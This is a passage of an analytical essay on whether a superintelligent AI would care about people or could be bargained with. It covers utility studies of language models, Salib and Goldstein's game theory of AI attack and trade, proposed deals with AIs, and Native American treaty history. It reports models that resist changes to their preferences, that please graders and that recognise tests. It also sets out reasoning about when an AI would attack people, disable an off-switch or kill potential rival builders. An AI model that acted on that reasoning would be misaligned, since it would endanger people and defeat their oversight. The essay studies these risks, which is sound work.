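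The numbers fitted the choices of larger models better. The largest models showed circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, in fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled triples. Random answers would have produced far more of these, so the largest models' choices reflect some fairly stable ranking.

The developers would not have asked for parts of that ranking. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. If asked directly, the model might deny preferring one nationality to another.

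The ten-to-one figure is less solid than it sounds, because it can come from a model that is bad at taking quantity into account as well as from one that strongly favours a nationality. The researchers assumed that the value of saving *N* lives is *a* ln *N* + *b*, and fitted *a* and *b* for each country. If *a* is the same for both countries, the exchange rate between them is *e* raised to the power *d*/*a*, where *d* is the difference between their values of *b*. If *d* is 1.15 in Japan's favour, a model that responds strongly to the number of lives, with *a* = 2, gives a rate of about 1.8 to one. A model that hardly responds to the number, with *a* = 0.5, gives about ten to one for the same *d*.

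If an AI valued human lives on the same logarithmic curve, counting from a single life, saving 8 million people would have 70 per cent of the value of saving 8 billion. Nobody should expect the curve to hold at that scale, but the example shows how an AI could care about human lives and still have little reason to save most of them.

The outcomes in these questions were also hypothetical. A critic of a similar experiment, in which language models played a game involving animals, pointed out that the models probably knew no animal was at risk. Someone who runs over pedestrians in a video game would not necessarily enjoy doing it in the street. Mazeika and colleagues partly anticipated this objection by asking open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option they had ranked highest a little over 60 per cent of the time, so the rankings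 predict other answers fairly well, but this does not show whether they predict actions.

Some findings were encouraging. Larger models were more strongly opposed to gaining power by force. The researchers also retrained a model to match the preferences of a citizens' assembly simulated from US census data, which reduced its political bias even in situations that had not come up in training. Makers can therefore change at least what a model says it prefers.

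Mazeika and colleagues report a result that bears on the dispute between Tegmark and Omohundro. When they added outcomes in which a model's own preferences would later be reversed, larger models disfavored reversals of strong preferences more. This fits Omohundro's view that a mind wants to keep its goals, though the researchers stress that it does not show today's models actively resisting changes. If the tendency continued, an AI would try to keep its values, whether it cared about people or valued ten Americans as much as one Japanese person.

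### From trained models to a superintelligence

Some sceptics think everyday experience provides better evidence than either experiment. Companies have released many capable AI agents onto the internet, and almost none has tried to conquer the world. This counts against the idea that any intelligent machine is bound to seek power. It is weaker evidence about whether AIs care about people, because none of those agents could have succeeded. The dam company behaved well while the scent factory cost 12 units.

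Tests of current models have the same limitation. If a model breaks promises to please a grader, developers can study the fault and try to correct it, but a pass shows only that the model behaves well at its present level of ability, in situations that researchers thought of and could stage. Højmark and colleagues are also unsure that their method will keep working, because a more capable model might notice that someone had planted its beliefs and hide the behaviour the test is meant to detect. They already found models that recognised simpler versions of the test and sided with the users because they expected a grader to reward that.

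Still, the experiments undermine the assumption that an AI must be indifferent to people. Models differ in whom they try to please, and training affects this, so people have an influence over AIs that ants never had over builders. But developers have so far been better at changing what models do than at finding out why they do it.

### Hinton's mother and baby

Rogelberg reported in August 2025 that Hinton hopes for a motherly AI. This comparison replaces the builder and the ants with a mother and her baby, so the stronger party already cares about the weaker one. Entrepreneur reports that Hinton calls a mother controlled by her baby "the only model" of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one. "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me," he said, according to Contemporary Quotations' *Hinton and AI*.

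A baby is about as helpless as an ant. It has nothing to trade and could not stop an adult from abandoning it, and looking after it takes years of work and lost sleep. Most babies survive anyway because their parents care deeply about them. Hinton's example of a mother is a useful correction to the ant comparison because she cares enough to make a large sacrifice, whereas Harris's pedestrians would not give up a building for an ant.

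The mother-and-baby comparison does not explain how to produce such care in an AI, and Hinton admits that he doesn't know how to do it technically. A baby benefits from its mother's care without having designed it, because that care evolved over millions of years in which mammals that neglected their young left fewer descendants. AI developers would have to get a similar result from training, but the o3 snapshots learned in training to satisfy the grader instead.

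A baby also has quite limited control over its mother. It can cry, and she usually responds because she wants it to be well. A carer who only wanted the crying to stop could sedate it. Training an AI to keep people satisfied might produce either kind of carer, and the absence of complaints would not show which.

Even a devoted mother constantly overrules her baby. TechCentral.ie (2026) quotes Hinton arguing for AI mothers over AI assistants because you can fire an assistant but "you can't fire your mother". He sees this as an advantage, since people couldn't dismiss a superintelligence anyway. But it also means that if developers got the maternal instinct slightly wrong, nobody could correct it. Humanity might then stay under the AI's care permanently, whereas human children eventually grow up and make their own decisions.

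Fortune (2025) remarked that Hinton was invoking ideals of traditional femininity. Fathers and adoptive parents also make sacrifices for children, so the comparison does not depend on the parent being a mother. Another example is people who look after relatives with severe dementia, often for years, and arrange their days around what the patient needs. These carers usually remember the person from before the illness, and many have promised to look after them. An AI would have no such memories of humanity unless its training gave it something with the same effect.

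## Whether humans could bargain with a stronger AI

If training fails to make an AI care about people, they may still be able to bargain with it. Unlike ants, people have things to offer, and they could punish an AI for breaking a promise, at least for now. In the sparing inequality, anything they could withhold adds to the gains from dealing with them, and any damage they could do in a fight adds to what the AI would lose by removing them.

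### What people control today

People own all the computers that AI runs on. They also make the chips, run the power stations and replace the parts that fail. The law treats an AI as its developer's property, so a company can retrain or delete a model it dislikes, and the police would help the company if someone tried to interfere.

| What people control | What they could do with it | How they could lose it |
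|---|---|---|
| Chips | Stop making or selling them | AI designs the chips and robots run the factories |
| Electricity | Cut off a data centre | AI runs the grid, or data centres build their own power stations |
| Repair | Refuse to replace failed parts | Robots do the maintenance |
| Legal ownership | Retrain or delete a model | Owners leave their decisions to AI, and so do the officials who enforce ownership |

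People could lose any of these things without an AI seizing them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that ordinary competition could be enough. A firm that lets AI choose its suppliers and investments will tend to beat a firm that waits for a manager to check every decision. The faster firm's shareholders still own it, but they understand less and less of what it does, and they would lose customers to a rival if they took back control.

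Kulveit and colleagues think that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people to function. In the United States, workers' pay equals about 60 per cent of GDP and consumer spending about 70 per cent. Workers can strike, and a government that depends on their taxes has a reason to keep them educated and reasonably content. Governments funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can ignore them more. A government funded by taxes from AI companies might do the same. Even a dictator needs soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd, but an army of machines might never refuse.

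Trying to fix one of these losses can make another worse. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy food after their wages collapse. But they then rely for their income on a government that no longer needs them.

People may also get little warning before they lose the power to strike. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise at first as AI spreads, then collapse before AI can do every task, so workers' pay would peak shortly before they lost that power.

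*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. That assumption is questionable, since people who still vote and run the power stations could slow AI down, but they would have to act together. If engineers at one data centre refuse to repair it, its owner can move the work to another, and a country that restricts AI to protect wages may fall behind one that doesn't.

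### A game of attack and trade

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Salib and the philosopher Goldstein use game theory to ask when people and AI would leave each other alone. They consider an AI of "moderate power", roughly as capable as people, whose goals differ from people's. Each side can attack or hold back. People attack by switching the AI off, retraining it or taking total control of it, and the AI attacks by permanently preventing people from pursuing their goals.

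| | People attack | People hold back |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI holds back** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If people attack, the AI gets a payoff of 1,000 by fighting and nothing by holding back. If people hold back, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. The AI therefore does better by attacking whatever people do, and people face the same choice. Both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise without either side hating the other. For example, a company whose AI shares 40 per cent of its goals would prefer one that shares 80 per cent, while the AI would prefer to go on existing.

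A peace treaty would not help, because if the AI broke it and won, no court would be left to hear a lawsuit. A legal right not to be deleted might help, but not reliably. Suppose people grant the AI that right but keep making it work for them, with payoffs of 1,500 for the AI and 3,500 for people. The AI prefers this to a fight, and people prefer it to leaving the AI alone. But if a surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the two sides would have only 3,999 to share. No division would then satisfy both, because the AI would need more than 1,000 to obey and people would need more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to leaving the AI alone.

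Salib and Goldstein propose to let AIs sign contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. An AI might invent a vaccine in return for computing time. Each side would be tempted to take what it was promised and give nothing back, but if a court can enforce the bargain, both do better by keeping it, and each gains 3 units per round. A surprise attack could win 5,000 units, but it can happen only once, while trade can continue. After 1,667 rounds, each side has earned 5,001 units, more than it could have won by attacking.

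### What the result depends on

The number 1,667 depends on an assumption about what an attacker keeps. In the model, an attack sets the attacker's total at 5,000 whatever it has already earned, so an AI that had made 6,000 from trade would lose by attacking. A real AI would keep what it had already bought, such as a warehouse of chips, so it would compare the 5,000 with the trade still to come and attack once it expected fewer than 1,667 further rounds. People who saw that moment coming would want to attack first. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that cooperation requires a game with no fixed last round, but trade has something close to one if everyone can see that robots will soon do all the work people sell.

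Impatience causes a similar problem. Salib and Goldstein leave it out, saying that including it would generally just mean more rounds, but this is true only up to a point. If each round is worth a fraction *d* less than the one before, endless trade is worth 3/*d* in total, which is below 5,000 whenever *d* is above 0.06 per cent. With one round a day, that rate is about 20 per cent a year. An AI that saw more than a one in five chance each year that the arrangement would collapse would therefore attack, however long trade could in principle last.

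Even when trade is worth more than an attack, each side will attack if it expects the other to. Suppose trade is worth 10,000 to each side if both stick to it. An AI should then trade if it thinks the chance that people will too is above one in six. If trade is worth only 5,500, the AI should trade only if it thinks that chance is above two in three. Salib and Goldstein think people should grant the rights early, while AI is still weak enough to exploit, because giving up the profit from exploiting it would show that they are sincere.

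The two sides also have to be fairly evenly matched. In one of their examples, a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each can expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both prefer any settlement that gives each of them more than that. If the AI would instead win 99 times out of 100 and the war would destroy only 1 per cent, the AI can expect 98 per cent from fighting and people about 1, so any settlement both would accept leaves people with between 1 and 2 per cent. Two per cent of the solar system would be far more than people need, but 2 per cent of the Earth's farmland would feed only a small minority of them.

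Courts could not enforce contracts against an AI that could defeat the police, so it would keep its contracts only if it wanted to. Salib and Goldstein do not claim otherwise. They write that if an AI could overpower humanity with little loss to itself, "we are dead either way", with or without rights. To keep AIs from becoming that strong, they propose forbidding them to improve themselves without human oversight or to buy weapons or political influence, with heavy fines for violations. But the rights would also let an AI earn money, which would help it evade these rules.

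Finally, people need something to sell. Comparative advantage could give them that even if AI did everything better, but Salib and Goldstein point out that this depends on what the AI is short of. They imagine an AI that wants only to find prime numbers. If it is short of chips, it gains by paying people to look after its servers, because a maintenance robot would need chips and people don't. If it is short of energy, people compete with it for that energy, and it does better to let them starve.

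The game is therefore a good argument about AIs that people could still defeat, but it helps little with the superintelligence in the ant comparison. It matters for that case mainly if a fair arrangement made early could last as the AI grew stronger.

### Offering a deal to an AI

Some researchers want to start bargaining with AI before any law changes. Nardo (2025), in *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, suggests how a company could make a promise an AI would have reason to believe. The AI would work safely and usefully for a fixed term, such as two years, and the company would pay for the work later. Since an AI can't sue, the company would sign contracts with several people the AI trusts, who could sue if the company didn't pay. Each of them would also promise to spend the money as the AI asked. The law would not enforce that promise, so the AI would have to choose people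 with a reputation for keeping their word. Nardo's suggestions include Christiano, Greenblatt and Wei Dai.

The AI also has to believe that the contracts exist. One commenter objected that a company could fake them, and Nardo had no clever solution. Companies often lie to their models to test them, as Apollo Research and OpenAI did with invented memos and manuals. A model that knew about such experiments would have good reason to distrust a memo that offered it money.

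An AI that could browse the internet and hold video calls would be harder to fool, since a company can forge an email from Wei Dai more easily than a long conversation with him. But it would also be harder to monitor, so people can make their offer easier to believe only by giving up some of the control that makes the AI willing to bargain.

Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* offers a partial remedy. A company would reserve a pair of markers for statements it guarantees to be true. It would train its models to recognise the markers, prevent users from typing them, and publish a quarterly compliance report. Forethought hopes that years of public discussion of the policy would reach the models through their training data and be hard to fake. It concedes that no law forbids defrauding an AI.

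Other critics of Nardo's proposal worry that it could work too well. One feared that it would make blackmail by AI more credible, and that prominent researchers would feel indebted to an AI that was very good at manipulating them. Another doubted that anyone should pay an AI before the danger from rogue AI is over, because the money might help it carry out a longer-term plan. Nardo largely agreed and would give AIs no control over large resources until then. This protects people, but the AI would have to wait an unknown number of years and rely on the word of a few humans. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends smaller deals that both sides can complete and check quickly.

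A further objection is that a sufficiently advanced AI will always gain more by breaking a deal than by keeping it. Suppose an AI has a 1 per cent chance of taking over the world, and gets nothing if it tries and fails. If it thinks people are only 50 per cent likely to keep their promise, they have to offer it more than 2 per cent of the world to make it prefer the deal. They have to offer more than 20 per cent if its chance of taking over is 10 per cent, and no offer is large enough if its chance is 50 per cent.

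Nardo accepts this and has weaker AIs in mind, such as a fifth or sixth generation of Claude, which is about where Anthropic's models are now. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* also focuses on AIs that are unlikely to succeed in a takeover but could help people stop a more dangerous successor. Such deals might give people more time, but not a way to bargain with the successor itself.

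### When ability makes people a threat

People can threaten as well as trade. Salib and Goldstein suggest an off-switch for AI, which could deter an attack even if it sometimes failed. A switch that worked 40 per cent of the time, leaving the AI with nothing when it did, would cut the AI's expected value from a surprise attack from 5,000 to 3,000, which is no more than it gets by leaving people alone. They also mention a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI seized power. This might hurt an AI badly while people carried on with older computers.

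But an AI would then have a reason to disable the switch and stop anyone who might build another. Soares makes a broader version of this point in *But why would the AI kill us?* He argues that people who have just built one superintelligence could build a second, which might be a real danger to the first. The AI could watch everyone and stop any such project, but clever people would keep trying to get round the surveillance, and Soares expects that killing them would be easier.

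An AI that would ignore ants might still kill people who know how to make a superintelligence, because they could build a rival to it. Builders have no such reason to destroy an anthill, since ants can't compete with them. Wells's artilleryman hoped that the Martians would overlook him as harmless vermin, but people who could build a rival AI are not harmless to it.

Christiano replied that containing people would take very few resources. He thinks even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to reduce the chance of serious trouble from humanity to much less than one in a billion. For example, if each person had one of Shulman's guards and each guard ran on 100 watts, together they would use 0.8 terawatts, or about 2 parts in a thousand trillion of the Sun's output.

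On Earth, though, 0.8 terawatts is about a fifth of all the electricity people generate today. An AI that had just taken over and still needed that electricity to secure its position might decide that guards would use too much power. Christiano allows for this, and says a weak AI may have trouble making sure people are not a threat without killing them.

It would be simpler for such an AI to take over the large data centres and the few factories that make advanced chips than to guard everyone. Nobody can build a superintelligence without a great many of those chips, so this would remove most of the danger Soares describes without killing anyone. It would also take away most of what people have to bargain with. They would then be safe from an AI that feared them, but if it later wanted their land, they could do little except ask to keep it.

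### Treaties with Native Americans

Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade prevents violence. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading together have less religious conflict today, and Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. The history of North America is a harder test of this claim, because one side kept growing stronger until it no longer needed the other.

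Europeans traded with Native Americans, although people who repeat Yudkowsky's example of the European arrival in the Americas sometimes suppose that Europeans took the land without trading at all. They bought furs and deerskins from Native Americans for some two centuries, and Massachusetts for a time accepted Native shell beads as legal money. Colonists, and later the United States, also acquired much of the land by purchase or treaty. The legal historian Stuart Banner, in *How the Indians Lost Their Land* (2005), places most of these transfers between free sale and conquest. Settlers usually wanted a legal document, but as their power grew they increasingly set the rules under which Native Americans sold.

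The balance of power made a large difference. In *The Middle Ground* (1991), the historian Richard White describes the Great Lakes region, where for several generations neither the French nor the Native nations could get their way by force. The French needed furs and military allies, so they gave presents and worked out shared customs for trade and for settling murders. Native nations could also play the European empires against one another. They lost most of that advantage when France gave up its mainland territory in 1763 and Britain stopped supporting them after the War of 1812. By then the United States wanted farmland far more than furs or allies.

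Trade could even help the stronger side take the weaker side's land. In 1803 President Thomas Jefferson wrote privately to William Henry Harrison, governor of the Indiana Territory, that he would be glad to see influential Native Americans run into debt at government trading posts. When they could not pay their debts, he explained, "they become willing to lop them off by a cession of lands". Each purchase on credit was a voluntary exchange of the kind Salib and Goldstein want to encourage.

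By 1830 the Cherokee had a written constitution, a newspaper and American lawyers to rely on, as well as trade. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia had no authority over their territory, but Georgia ignored the ruling and President Andrew Jackson did not enforce it. In 1835 a small group of Cherokee signed a treaty giving up the land without authority from their government. Soldiers forced out about 16,000 people in 1838, and historians often estimate that around 4,000 died.

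A promise also has to bind everyone on the stronger side. In 1763 Britain forbade its colonists to settle west of the Appalachians, but many did anyway. In 1868 the United States promised the Black Hills to the Lakota, but prospectors rushed in after an army expedition found gold there in 1874, and Congress took the hills in 1877. People who made a deal with one AI would face the same problem if its rivals or successors did not honor it.

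Disease, as well as bargaining, decided the outcome. European diseases killed a very large share of the Native population, though historians disagree about how large, and no treaty could have prevented that. The weaker side did not lose everything. The United States recognises more than 570 tribes today and holds about 56 million acres in trust for them and their members, a little over 2 per cent of the country.

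Some of the old agreements were later enforced. In 1974 a federal judge ruled that treaties from the 1850s entitled tribes in Washington State to up to half of the harvestable salmon at their traditional fishing places. State officials had arrested Native fishermen for years, and the tribes lacked the power to make the state comply. They won because the United States still had courts that took its promises seriously, and a superintelligence might have no comparable institution.
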